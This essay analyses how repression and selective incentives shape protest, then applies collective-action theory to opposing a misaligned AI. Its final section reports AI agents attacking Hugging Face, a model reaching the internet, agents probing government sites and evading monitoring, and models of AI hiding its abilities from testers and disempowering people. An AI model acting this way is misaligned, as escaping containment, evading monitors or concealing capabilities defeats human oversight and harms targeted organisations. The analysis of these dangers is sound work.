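Protest can also spread much more widely after repression even when most people could still stay at home in relative safety. In July 2024 students in Bangladesh were protesting against a quota system for government jobs. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (Siddiqui and Roy, 2025) reports that six protesters died on 16 July. One was Abu Sayeed, a 23-year-old student, and a video of the police shooting him spread quickly online. The government shut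 down mobile internet and later imposed a shoot-on-sight curfew. Lawyers, garment workers and rickshaw pullers joined the students, and the protesters began to demand the resignation of the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. She fled the country on 5 August.

Siddiqui and Roy estimate that repression increased protest locally, but that this effect was statistically insignificant until the first wave of killings, around 16 July. They attribute the change to moral shock. However, on 14 July Hasina had publicly likened the students to the children of wartime collaborators, and the next day members of her party's student wing attacked protesters. Because these events were so close together, the estimates cannot show which one caused the change, or whether people reacted to the killings themselves or to the video.

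Protest may also have been growing under its own momentum, which Siddiqui and Roy consider important too. Bangladesh attracts attention because its uprising succeeded, so it cannot show how often repression has this effect.

It is also a weak case against the third premise. The security forces fired indiscriminately, which endangered bystanders, but marching was presumably still more dangerous than staying indoors. If outrage brought people out despite that risk, then the premise more likely to have failed is the fourth, that people weigh only their own gains and losses. The size of the crowds may also have made people think the government could fall, which is an opportunity rather than a threat.

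### When repression deters

In other cases repression has reduced protest. Siddiqui and Roy cite a study of police records from Belarus in the early 1990s that found this effect, especially for weak groups. Another study found that repression generally reduced protest in South Africa under apartheid. That does not contradict Goldstone and Tilly's account of the 1980s, because protest can grow during a crackdown and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been.

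The kind of repression seems to matter. Research on the German far right in the early 1990s found that police intervention tended to escalate protest, while bans and trials reduced participation. Kalyvas and Kocher expect governments that can identify rebels accurately to deter recruits better, because people who stay out can then feel safe. On this view, recruitment should be highest where the state is absent or extremely violent, provided the rebel organisation survives.

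The evidence on extreme violence is mixed. Kalyvas and Kocher cite one study suggesting that indiscriminate violence may have worked against rebels in Chechnya and another that reached the opposite conclusion about Nepal. Differences in the rebels' ability to protect civilians could explain the contrast, but testing that would require data on the dangers people faced inside and outside the rebel groups.

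## How rulers use private rewards, exclusion and the removal of organisers

A government that can identify rebels can kill or jail them, but it can also dismiss them from their jobs, evict them from public housing or stop their pensions. People who stayed at home keep their jobs, housing and pensions. These penalties are selective incentives, like the ones rebels use, but they discourage people from joining the rebellion.

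### What a threatened benefit costs the rebels

Suppose the shopkeeper receives a housing subsidy worth 5,000, which the government will stop paying if she joins an uprising that fails. This raises *F*, the punishment for failure, from 10,000 to 15,000. With an 80 per cent chance of failure, her expected punishment rises by 4,000, and the reward that rebels must promise her rises from about 42,500 to about 62,500. The rebels must add 20,000 to offset a subsidy of 5,000 because they can pay her only if they win, and she is four times as likely to lose the subsidy as to receive the reward.

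The table compares this with other measures, each taken on its own.

| Ruler's action | Reward the rebels must promise |
|---|---|
| None | 42,500 |
| Stops the subsidy if she joins and the uprising fails | 62,500 |
| Stops the subsidy for good as soon as she joins | 67,500 |
| Doubles the punishment to 20,000 | 82,500 |
| Halves the chance of success to 10 per cent | 95,000 |

The ruler could also hire her to serve in a loyal militia. The wage would deter her much as the subsidy does, because she would lose it by joining the rebels, and hiring her would add one person to the ruler's forces.

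Threatening to withdraw benefits is especially useful to a government that would rather not use violence. When the police were holding back, the shopkeeper expected to lose 210 by marching, which pride or her choir's disappointment might outweigh. With her subsidy also at stake, she expects to lose 4,210. But the threat is less effective when the government is more likely to fall. If the armed uprising had a 60 per cent chance of success, the same subsidy would add only about 3,300 to the reward she needed.

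Giving everyone an extra 5,000, rebels included, would have almost no effect on her decision. A new government would then be worth 45,000 to her instead of 50,000, but with a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome, her expected benefit from joining would fall by only 0.005. Apolte therefore criticises the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for assuming that a dictator must leave the population a certain income to prevent a revolt. On Tullock's reasoning, a benefit that everyone receives deters revolt only if the ruler can take it away from those who join. (Higher incomes might also make people less angry, which would reduce *E*.)

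### Revenue, records and police

Rebels have to find money for rewards and convince recruits they will be paid. Promising 62,500 each to a crowd of 800,000 would commit them to 50 billion. Without the threat to the subsidy, the total would be 34 billion. The ruler already has tax revenue and pays the subsidy anyway, so excluding someone saves 5,000. People also know the government can stop their monthly payment, while the rebels' promise depends on a treasury the rebels do not yet control.

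Oliver's comparison of rewards and penalties also implies an advantage for the ruler. Penalties take few resources when nearly everyone complies, and the great majority of people stay at home during most uprisings.

The ruler still has to know who joined and have something to withhold. A state that employs much of the population has personnel records and can threaten to take away people's jobs. According to Carnegie Endowment's *How the Moscow Protests Reveal a Schism in Russia's Middle Class* (2019), the Russian state's role in the economy grew from 31.2 per cent of GDP in 2000 to 43.8 per cent in 2017, by the most conservative estimates. The article adds that the authorities can easily get people who depend on the state to attend pro-government rallies, or draw them away from protests with free music festivals.

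### Missing state employees in Russian crowds

*Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm* (2017), by the political scientist Bryn Rosenfeld, examines whether state employment keeps people away from protests. Few people in a general survey will have attended any particular protest, so Rosenfeld adapted a method that epidemiologists use to study rare diseases. She compared survey data from people at mass demonstrations against electoral fraud with detailed data on the population.

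In a hypothetical city with 100,000 professionals, 40 per cent work for the state. If 1,000 professionals march and only 250 of them are state employees, then state employees marched at half the rate of the others. At the same rate, 500 state employees would have marched, 250 more than did.

Rosenfeld found that state-sector professionals in Russia were significantly less likely to protest than those in the private sector, even after she controlled for ideology. She estimated that another 90,000 people would have joined the demonstrations if the two groups had protested at the same rate. She attributed the pattern to selective incentives interacting with people's own resources.

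That estimate assumes that the jobs themselves kept people from protesting. Cautious people may prefer secure state jobs, and might have stayed away from protests wherever they worked. State employment may also change what people want. In *State Dependency and the Limits of Middle Class Support for Democracy*, Rosenfeld (2020) used employment histories from 27 post-communist countries and found that state careers under autocracy reduced support for democracy, especially among middle-class professionals. People who have come to prefer the government don't need to be threatened to stay home. But ideology cannot easily explain the whole Russian result, because Rosenfeld controlled for it there.

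### Welfare for potential protesters in China

China's largest social assistance programme, the Minimum Livelihood Guarantee (Dibao), pays cash to poor households. *Buying Inertia* (Pan, 2015) argues that officials also use it to keep potential protesters quiet. Pan describes a healthy man in his forties in Qingdao who had recently left prison and was threatening to protest over an injury he had suffered there. Informants told the residents' committee, which runs government programmes in the neighbourhood, and the committee immediately helped him get Dibao. Ten minutes' walk away, another committee told a street vendor with an injured husband that she need not apply.

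Pan tested this favouritism by posting requests for help with Dibao on county government web forums across China. Every request described financial hardship, and a randomly chosen half also included a threat of collective action. County governments replied publicly to 21 per cent of the requests without a threat and 32 per cent of those with one. The share that explained directly how to apply rose from 13 to 19 per cent. A helpful reply commits an official to much less than a monthly payment does, so the experiment shows which requests got attention but not who received money.

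To study payments, Pan surveyed 97 neighbourhoods in four cities. Almost all had "block captains", mostly older women who are supposed to keep the committee informed about their neighbours. Pan could classify 88 of the neighbourhoods, based on whether residents knew who the captains were, and judged the captains effective informants in 28. She used former prisoners to represent people likely to cause unrest. In neighbourhoods with effective informants, the estimated probability that at least one former prisoner was receiving Dibao was 43 per cent, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere.

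These estimates are imprecise because only 12 neighbourhoods reported any former prisoners among the recipients. Some cities also guarantee Dibao to everyone leaving prison, perhaps to prevent crime rather than protest. The study shows whom officials favour but does not test whether the payments prevent disruption. Most of the disruption officials feared was small and posed no direct threat to the regime, so the results are only indirect evidence about revolution.

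Payments can also help the government watch the people who receive them. Vortherms's (2022) review of Pan's later book, *Welfare for Autocrats*, describes how officials used Dibao to gather information on potential troublemakers and make them dependent on the state. A government that knows its most likely opponents and pays part of their income can threaten to stop the payments.

### When payments encourage protest

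Paying people who protest can teach others to protest. Pan describes how veterans in a county in Jiangxi province petitioned together in 2006 and received Dibao of 100 yuan a month. They petitioned again the next year, and the county doubled the payment and promised annual increases of 15 per cent. In 2010 thousands of veterans protested in the provincial capital. Some had concluded that they would never get anything unless they petitioned together.

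An official who pays people not to protest wants to keep the reason secret, unlike a politician who buys votes and is happy for others to hear about it. Pan argues that officials therefore try to pay potential protesters before they protest, and choose recipients who are also poor enough to qualify. Dibao's complicated rules make this easier. A committee can reject one poor family because relatives give it money, but advise another to stop accepting such help while its application is under review.

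Neighbours may still suspect favouritism. Committees had an estimated 55 per cent probability of naming residents' complaints as a main difficulty of running Dibao where former prisoners received it, compared with 20 per cent where they did not. In one Zhengzhou neighbourhood, angry residents blocked the entrance to the committee's office and threatened its members' families.

Informers are also hard to recruit. Block captains learn about people's private lives only if their neighbours trust them, and they can lose that trust by passing on what they hear, so appointing more captains does not guarantee better information.

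### Keeping the enforcers loyal

A ruler also needs enforcers to identify rebels, cut off their benefits and arrest them, and these enforcers need a reason to obey. Fear stops people, including the enforcers, from criticising the ruler, so the ruler can't easily tell who supports the government and who is planning to overthrow it. Wintrobe calls this the Dictator's Dilemma. The usual response is to "overpay" supporters with subsidised goods, high wages or favoured projects.

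Repression and loyalty both cost money, and in Wintrobe's model, adding more of one while the other stays the same increases the ruler's power by less each time. A government that spends everything on police will therefore be weaker than one that also buys some support. Wintrobe argues that dictatorships collapse when they can no longer afford the power they need to control people, or no longer have enough power to raise the money for it.

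Promises to enforcers also lose value when the government looks likely to fall. Suppose a police officer will receive a bonus worth 20,000 for staying loyal if the government survives, but the rebels will impose a punishment equivalent to a loss of 15,000 if they win. When survival is 90 per cent likely, he expects to gain 16,500 by staying loyal. When it is only 30 per cent likely, he expects to lose 4,500. The ruler may have to offer him more just as revenue is falling.

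Tullock expected senior officials, rather than the public, to overthrow dictators, so a dictator's best-paid supporters can be his most dangerous. Apolte explains that this makes a dictator accountable to these officials in a way that he is not to ordinary citizens. Taking money from pensions to please his generals may therefore make him safer, even if it makes him less popular.

### Targeting the organisers

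A movement has many followers but may have only a few organisers. The organiser in the earlier example expected a net gain of 40,000 from leading a revolt. A ruler could buy the organiser off with a government post worth more than that, in exchange for giving up the revolt, or deter the organiser by raising the punishment for organising from 50,000 to more than 100,000. Either would probably cost the ruler much less than deterring 800,000 followers one at a time.

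Even after rulers arrest the organiser, high office is still worth 500,000 to whoever leads the revolt next. The arrest changes that person's calculation only if it makes punishment seem more likely or more severe, or success less likely. A movement with many capable members can therefore replace leaders faster than one that depends on a single person's reputation or contacts.

Censors can make organising harder without arresting anyone. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors concentrated on social media posts that might lead to collective action, while leaving much criticism of the government online. This makes sense if protest is an assurance game, in which people who hate the government stay at home unless they know that others plan to come out. But hiding those plans could encourage protest among people like the Hong Kong students, who were more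 likely to march when they expected a smaller crowd.

In Guatemala the police used far more violent methods, making dissidents disappear during the civil war. In a 2016 study based on the police's secret files, Christopher Sullivan found that dissent tended to fall when the police attacked the hidden work of building an organisation, such as holding meetings and raising money, but tended to grow when they attacked open protests.

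### Hidden arrests and false charges

The public can learn from an open arrest that there is a movement to join. Titova, Canen and colleagues, in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, model a government that can repress activists after they organise but before the public decides whether to protest. Protest succeeds only if the activists have organised and the public joins them. People know that activists have organised if they hear about the repression, but remain unsure if the government conceals it.

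Concealment also makes it difficult to measure how well attacks on organisers work. Titova and colleagues used records from Brazil's truth commission and found that revealed and concealed repression were negatively correlated under the military regime. A fall in known arrests could therefore mean that the government was hiding more of them. It could also mean that activists had become too frightened to organise, leaving fewer people to arrest. A researcher who counted only known arrests might conclude that the government had become more tolerant.

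Governments can also hide the reason for a critic's arrest by bringing non-political charges. *Disguised Repression* (Pan, Xu and Xu, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 people in China, in which such charges made dissidents seem less moral and made respondents less willing to engage in dissent on their behalf. Pan and colleagues also analysed millions of social media posts from around the time of a 2013 crackdown on prominent critics. Critics with larger followings were more likely to face non-political charges, and those who faced them were less likely to receive public sympathy. Censors may have deleted some sympathetic posts, so the experiment is better evidence that the charges themselves reduce support.

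### Movements that outlasted the arrests

Some movements survive the loss of their leaders or gain support from it. In February 1956, a Montgomery grand jury indicted dozens of leaders of the bus boycott, including Martin Luther King, but the boycott continued until December. In East Germany, imprisonment may have given dissidents the contacts and standing to lead protests in 1989. Wintrobe cites a similar argument by Ginkel and Smith that people who protest under severe repression are more credible to the public and may become heroes.

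These examples cannot show how often arrests fail, because movements that eventually win are much better known than those that end when their leaders go to prison. Arrests can also delay a movement without destroying it. South Africa imprisoned Nelson Mandela and other leaders of the African National Congress in the early 1960s. Oliver Tambo led the organisation from exile, but organised resistance inside the country was weak for about a decade after the arrests. Mandela became president in 1994.

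## Would opposition to a misaligned AI face the same problem?

South Africa's government needed police officers to arrest Mandela and prison guards to hold him. Other rulers have fallen when they could no longer rely on such people to obey. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might one day hold power without depending on human police or guards.

Opposing a misaligned AI could mean preventing a company from building or deploying a dangerous system, or resisting one that had already taken control. No AI system has ruled a country, and Olson and Tullock wrote about conflicts between people, so the answers in this table are inferences from their reasoning.

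| | Preventing a dangerous system | Resisting a system in power |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must act** | Developers and governments, perhaps under public pressure | People who control something the system needs, or who can damage it |
| **Do those who stay out share the benefit?** | Yes, all over the world | Yes, unless the system rewards people who help it |
| **What acting costs** | A day for a marcher, a job for an employee, revenue for a company | Whatever punishment the system can impose |

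The first premise, that those who stay out share the benefits, applies more strongly here than in most rebellions. A victorious rebel army can keep confiscated land for its supporters, but nobody can limit the benefits of preventing a catastrophe to the people who helped prevent it.

### Citizens, companies and governments

A citizen who wants to prevent a global catastrophe belongs to a latent group of eight billion people. Suppose a nurse is certain that an AI project will kill everyone unless protesters stop it. She values the rest of her life at 5 million, and a day's march costs her 50. Her chance of deciding the outcome is one in a billion, so her expected gain from marching is 0.005, and she stays at home if she acts only on self-interest.

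As in Shadmehr's argument about revolution, even a slight concern for others would change her decision. The expected gain to eight billion people is 40 million, so she would march if she valued a stranger's life at just over a millionth of her own. If she thought the project had only a one in a thousand chance of being deadly, that value would have to be about a thousandth.

This suggests that selfishness alone cannot explain why few people march against AI. Those who don't march may also doubt that AI is dangerous or that a march would reduce the danger, or they may not multiply the tiny chance that their marching helps by the billions of lives at stake.

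A government could have enough at stake to act alone. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm worth 1,000 trillion, and a country with 4 per cent of the world's people would suffer 4 per cent of it. By Olson's condition, its government gains from paying the whole cost of prevention itself if that cost is below 40 trillion, which would make the world what Olson calls a privileged group.

A leading developer has less reason to act alone than you might expect from its size. Its owners and staff are a tiny fraction of the people at risk, but they receive much of the revenue from building the system. They have a stronger reason to be careful when an accident would hurt the company itself through lawsuits or lost customers.

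Even if the government in this example is willing to accept what it would lose by stopping, it can prevent the catastrophe alone only if nobody else builds the system afterwards.

### When everyone must stop, and when one party is enough

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods by how individual contributions combine. Suppose three developers take precautions that rate 10, 10 and 2. If precautions add up, the public's protection is 22. If protection is a weakest-link good, it equals the smallest contribution, 2, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. If it is a best-shot good, it equals the largest, 10, as when any one person's effort might win a prize for the whole community.

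Hirshleifer did not discuss AI, but his argument suggests that stopping every developer is a weakest-link good. Campaigners often reason this way. At a protest in San Francisco in November 2026, reported in Head Topics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis said that if one company or country stopped alone, its rivals would pull further ahead. The organisers of a proposed march in Washington want an international treaty because they think a ban in one country would leave others free to build superintelligence. They make this case in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

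Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions come closer to the best level for weakest-link goods than for ordinary public goods, because a party that shirks on a weakest-link good loses the benefit too. Contributions to best-shot goods fall further short than those to ordinary public goods. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments where players moved in sequence.

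Developers who cannot see what their rivals are doing face a harder problem. Suppose three developers each gain 10 from safety if all of them stop, and each loses 4 by stopping. In this assurance game, a developer who stops has a net gain of 6 if both rivals also stop, and a net loss of 4 if either continues. If the rivals decide independently, stopping is worthwhile only if the developer thinks each rival is at least 63 per cent likely to stop. With ten developers, that figure rises to 90 per cent.

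One developer who doubts the danger can also block the whole effort. If safety is worth only 3 to it and stopping means giving up 4, it will not stop, however much the others restrain themselves. The others would have to pay it more than 1 to stop, or threaten it with a penalty of more than 1 for continuing. Either would be a selective incentive that someone would have to supply.

However, stopping may not be a pure weakest-link good. A reader commenting on the post *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* objected that the United States could substantially reduce the danger by slowing down for a few months to a year at the right moment. If one country's delay gives researchers time to make later systems safer, partial efforts have value, and a government with enough at stake might slow down alone.

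Shutting down one identified system is closer to a best-shot good, because one party with access to its computers may be enough. Suppose a company, its data-centre operator and a government could each shut a system down. Each would gain 10 from having it off, minus 4 if it acted itself. Each would act if it were the only one able to, but would rather leave the job to another. If they cannot communicate and all follow the same strategy, each acts about 37 per cent of the time, and in a quarter of cases nobody does. With ten such parties, the share of cases in which nobody acts rises to more than a third.

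Often one party is clearly responsible for dealing with the AI, so the free-rider problem does not arise. When an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, the company contained the incident itself. To do this, it had to know what the model was doing and have the power to stop it, but it did not need many people to join in.

### If rulers no longer need people

Resistance would be harder if AI had already replaced the people whose refusal matters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money, and soldiers can refuse orders. As AI takes over this work, people lose these means of pressure, even if nobody deliberately takes them away.

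They identify two ways police and armies restrain a government. A government that treats its own forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly risks a coup. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Better surveillance might also let a government predict unrest and stop it before it could exert any pressure.

In Apolte's account of revolution, a crowd succeeds by changing what a military commander thinks is best for his career. If machines carry out the orders, there may be no such commander to win over. Threshold models would also work differently if the authorities could identify and detain the one person in a crowd of 100 who would break the first window, because the other 99 would never see anyone act and so would not act themselves.

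*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people as a whole could lose influence without any AI seizing power, even if each system does what its owner asks. Opponents would have no single system to overthrow, and each company or state would have its own reasons to keep automating. Kulveit and colleagues expect those that hold back to lose out to those that do not. They also warn that limits on AI will work much less well unless most countries adopt them, so prevention would again resemble a weakest-link good.

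Their evidence is mostly an analogy between a future automated state and governments that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from citizens and so can pay less attention to them. But even those governments need human soldiers and officials, so nobody has yet observed the case that matters most, a government that needs neither. AI agents may also not obey rulers as expected, since some have already acted outside their instructions. That could make a government less secure, but it would not necessarily help the public.

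### What people could withhold

Two economic models are about when a much stronger AI would still have reason to treat people well. Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI that bargains with humanity over resources and gives no weight to human welfare. Humans have leverage because they can supply something the AI needs or make it worse off if bargaining fails.

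Suppose humans need 20 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI will leave them no more than their two kinds of leverage are worth combined.

| Output the AI could produce without humans | Output humans could destroy | Largest share the AI would leave to humans | Enough for humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | Yes |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | No |
| 90% | 15% | 25% | Yes |
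| 100% | 15% | 15% | No |

These shares are upper limits. An AI with enough bargaining power could leave humans worse off than before even while it still depended on them. Mohseni assumes, but does not show with the model, that AI will become less dependent on humans as it grows more capable and that the losses humans can impose will shrink relative to its output.

Most of his results treat humanity as a single party, which sets aside the free-rider problem. In one exception, an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, and they compete until each gets no more than it would have had without an agreement. A coalition that controlled the whole supply could demand more, but each member could gain by undercutting the rest. Olson's competing firms failed to keep prices up for the same reason.

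A small group that controls something essential, such as advanced chips, would hold together more easily. But the leverage would belong to that group, which might or might not use it on everyone else's behalf. In an example Mohseni computes, the group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. He models an AI that is far stronger than humans, wants resources, and does not care about human welfare. In this model, the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot move to a rival AI's territory, and the AI is short-sighted.

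Part of this argument comes from Olson's later work on autocrats. Suppose people produce 100 a year. An AI that takes everything gets 100 once, because people then stop producing more than they need to survive. If it takes 40 a year instead, it has taken 120 after three years. A patient AI would therefore leave people enough to make production worthwhile.

Thompson's last defence is to withhold future output. If the AI steals everything above subsistence, people will not produce a surplus, so the AI has to pay for goods in advance. Unlike a strike, this threat hardly needs organisers. It is a rare example of resistance that avoids the free-rider problem, because a farmer who expects to lose her surplus has her own reason not to grow one, whatever her neighbours do.

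The threat works only while the AI wants something that people produce. If machines can make everything it needs, as in the last row of the table, a farmer's refusal does not hurt it. The threat may also be less credible than in a model where humanity decides as one, because several governments might each prefer to leave the burden of punishing the AI to another.

### Present and future victims

People also have to recognise that they are on the same side. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, ask why workers whose jobs AI already threatens get little support from those it may threaten later. In their model, a movement to restrict AI fights a series of battles with a movement to replace human work. Each side is divided into parts, and the odds in each battle depend on the sizes of the parts fighting it. A side loses once its opponent has pushed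 it back through all its parts.

If the replacement side is twice as strong overall and has two parts, a united opposition wins the whole conflict 33 per cent of the time. Its chance falls to 20 per cent if it splits into two parts and to 6 per cent if it splits into four. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the other side is strong enough.

Uniting requires an immediate sacrifice from each member. Suppose illustrators have already lost work and ask accountants to join them. Uniting would raise the chance of victory from 20 to 33 per cent, but would require a sacrifice that the accountants value at 100. If they value victory at 1,000, uniting is worth about 133 to them, so they join. If they think their own jobs are safe for years and value victory at only 500, uniting is worth about 67, so they refuse.

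People might also refuse to unite against a misaligned AI because they care little about the future or expect to gain from automation. Despair and overconfidence have the same effect, since people who think they will lose or win regardless see no benefit in uniting. Park and Tegmark give the example of digital artists, some of whom thought in 2022 that fears of AI were exaggerated and decided to wait. Within a year, image generators had improved greatly.

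Every member of the model's coalition has a veto, so an accountants' union cannot free ride, because its refusal would end the unity it hoped to benefit from. That may be true of an alliance of a few large organisations, but in a movement of a million people, each accountant could leave the effort to the others even if she fully understood the danger. The model therefore explains disunity without free riding, and a real movement could suffer from free riding as well.

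The historical evidence in the paper is also selective. Park and Tegmark quote industry leaders whose remarks could encourage each of these attitudes, but they acknowledge that the quotations do not prove that these leaders intended to divide the opposition. The quotations also do not show that anyone stayed out of the opposition because of such remarks.

### Would a shared danger unite people?

The best reason to expect an exception is that a misaligned AI might threaten everyone's life. Hirshleifer observed that people are unusually unselfish in disasters, and explained this by the weakest-link rule. When survival depends on each person doing their duty, anyone who shirks also endangers themselves. Fear of punishment also weakens if people expect to die anyway, as it did for the fighters in the Warsaw ghetto.

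In a flood, each family may be guarding its own section of the wall. The heads of a few companies and governments have a comparable role in opposing a misaligned AI, but most people, such as a nurse, can only try to influence those leaders.

People can also see a flood coming, whereas they disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. The Washington Post (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of the technology. The Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump believes fears of AI are overblown. In a weakest-link problem, a doubter who leads a major power can matter more than millions of people who are convinced of the danger.

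The danger may also be hard to detect. In Mohseni's model, a capable AI can have reason to hide its abilities if it expects humans to halt a system they know is powerful. Under some conditions every capable AI does this, even one that shares human goals, so humans learn little from tests. Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose influence even while the economy grows and public services improve. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that evaluators already have trouble predicting how AI will behave outside their tests (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

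Public support for control of AI in 2026 was much broader than turnout at protests. In a survey of voters published by the campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77 per cent agreed that AI must stay under human control, and 83 per cent that operators must be able to shut down powerful systems promptly. Yet only dozens marched in San Francisco on 17 September, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), and about a hundred gathered there in November. Hundreds marched in London that month, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

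One would expect this of a latent group, but one would also expect it if most people agreed with the statements and gave the subject little thought. A campaign's own survey is not the best measure of how strongly voters feel.

Some organisers have turned to bloc recruitment, which draws on groups that already exist. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout across the United States on 20 October, with partners that included National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. When people are recruited this way, a nurse's colleagues would notice if she stayed at work.

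### A march that waits for 100,000 people

The proposed march in Washington is a direct attempt to solve the assurance problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. People can pledge on the book's website to march for a treaty, but the organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people sign. They think a large march can be powerful, while a small one may send the wrong message.

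By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 per cent of the target. Another 1,896 had asked for updates. Earlier in the year, when there were 711 signatures, the page's designer had appealed for more, hoping that a total above 1,000 would make the march seem possible and attract others.

The condition protects people from travelling to Washington and finding almost nobody there. One reader of the appeal wrote that he would fly in for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000, so his participation was a strategic complement to other people's. But Olson's objection to conditional pledges still applies, because a sympathiser who expects others to reach the target can stay at home.

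Other readers doubted they could promise to attend on an unknown date, or thought smaller marches should come first. One recalled that in Moscow in 2011, a first big rally of 50,000 to 100,000 people showed others it was safe to join, and the next was about twice as large. The designer replied that organising 10,000 people would take nearly as much work as organising 100,000, and that the Russian example began with a crowd close to the size he wanted.

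### What the companies did in 2026

Developers took several steps that year to slow down or open themselves to scrutiny. These steps offer some evidence about prevention, though none was resistance to an AI already in power. If a developer has enough at stake to pay for safety on its own, we would expect it to act whatever its rivals do. We would expect a conditional cooperator to act only if it thinks its rivals will too, and a company protecting its reputation or revenue to do only as much as helps the business, even if much of the danger remains.

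In February, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This fits conditional cooperation in a weakest-link problem, because a pause achieves little if a rival immediately catches up and continues. But a company that cared only about market share would want the same exception.

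In July, protesters in San Francisco asked the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing if every other major company credibly did the same (Robin Sloan, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, 2026). A company would give up nothing unless all its rivals joined. Olson's objection to conditional pledges has less force here, because a company that refuses prevents the pause instead of benefiting from it without pausing itself. A company that would rather keep racing than see everyone stop still has no reason to promise.

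OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted training twice within three months. The first halt came after its agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. The second came after a research model reached the internet in September. This second halt lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October after the company tightened its security.

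OpenAI's stated condition for resuming training was better safeguards, not a halt by its rivals, so the pause does not look like conditional cooperation. The company could contain its own agents without anyone's help, and it had strong private reasons to do so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Other people benefited from the repairs without contributing to them, so for this narrow purpose OpenAI may have been the member that makes a group privileged. An 11-day pause is weak evidence about whether it would give up its position in the race.

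The clearest case of one company following another was over access for outside evaluators. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

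OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Anthropic had made its commitment first, so OpenAI's agreements look like conditional cooperation. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI also seems to have given in to the usual temptation to contribute less than the other party.

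Both companies had private reasons to invite evaluators in. Voluntary scrutiny may reassure customers and weaken the case for regulation, and the companies keep considerable control over it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group.

Even so, outside evaluators with enough access could check whether a company has really paused, and its rivals will keep a promise to pause in return only if they can tell. Evaluators can also find dangers that a company has missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

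Much of this information has to come from employees, who have more influence than a marcher and more to lose. The protesters in San Francisco on 17 September urged staff at both companies to resign. Each person who did so would lose a job, while everyone else would share any benefit. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.
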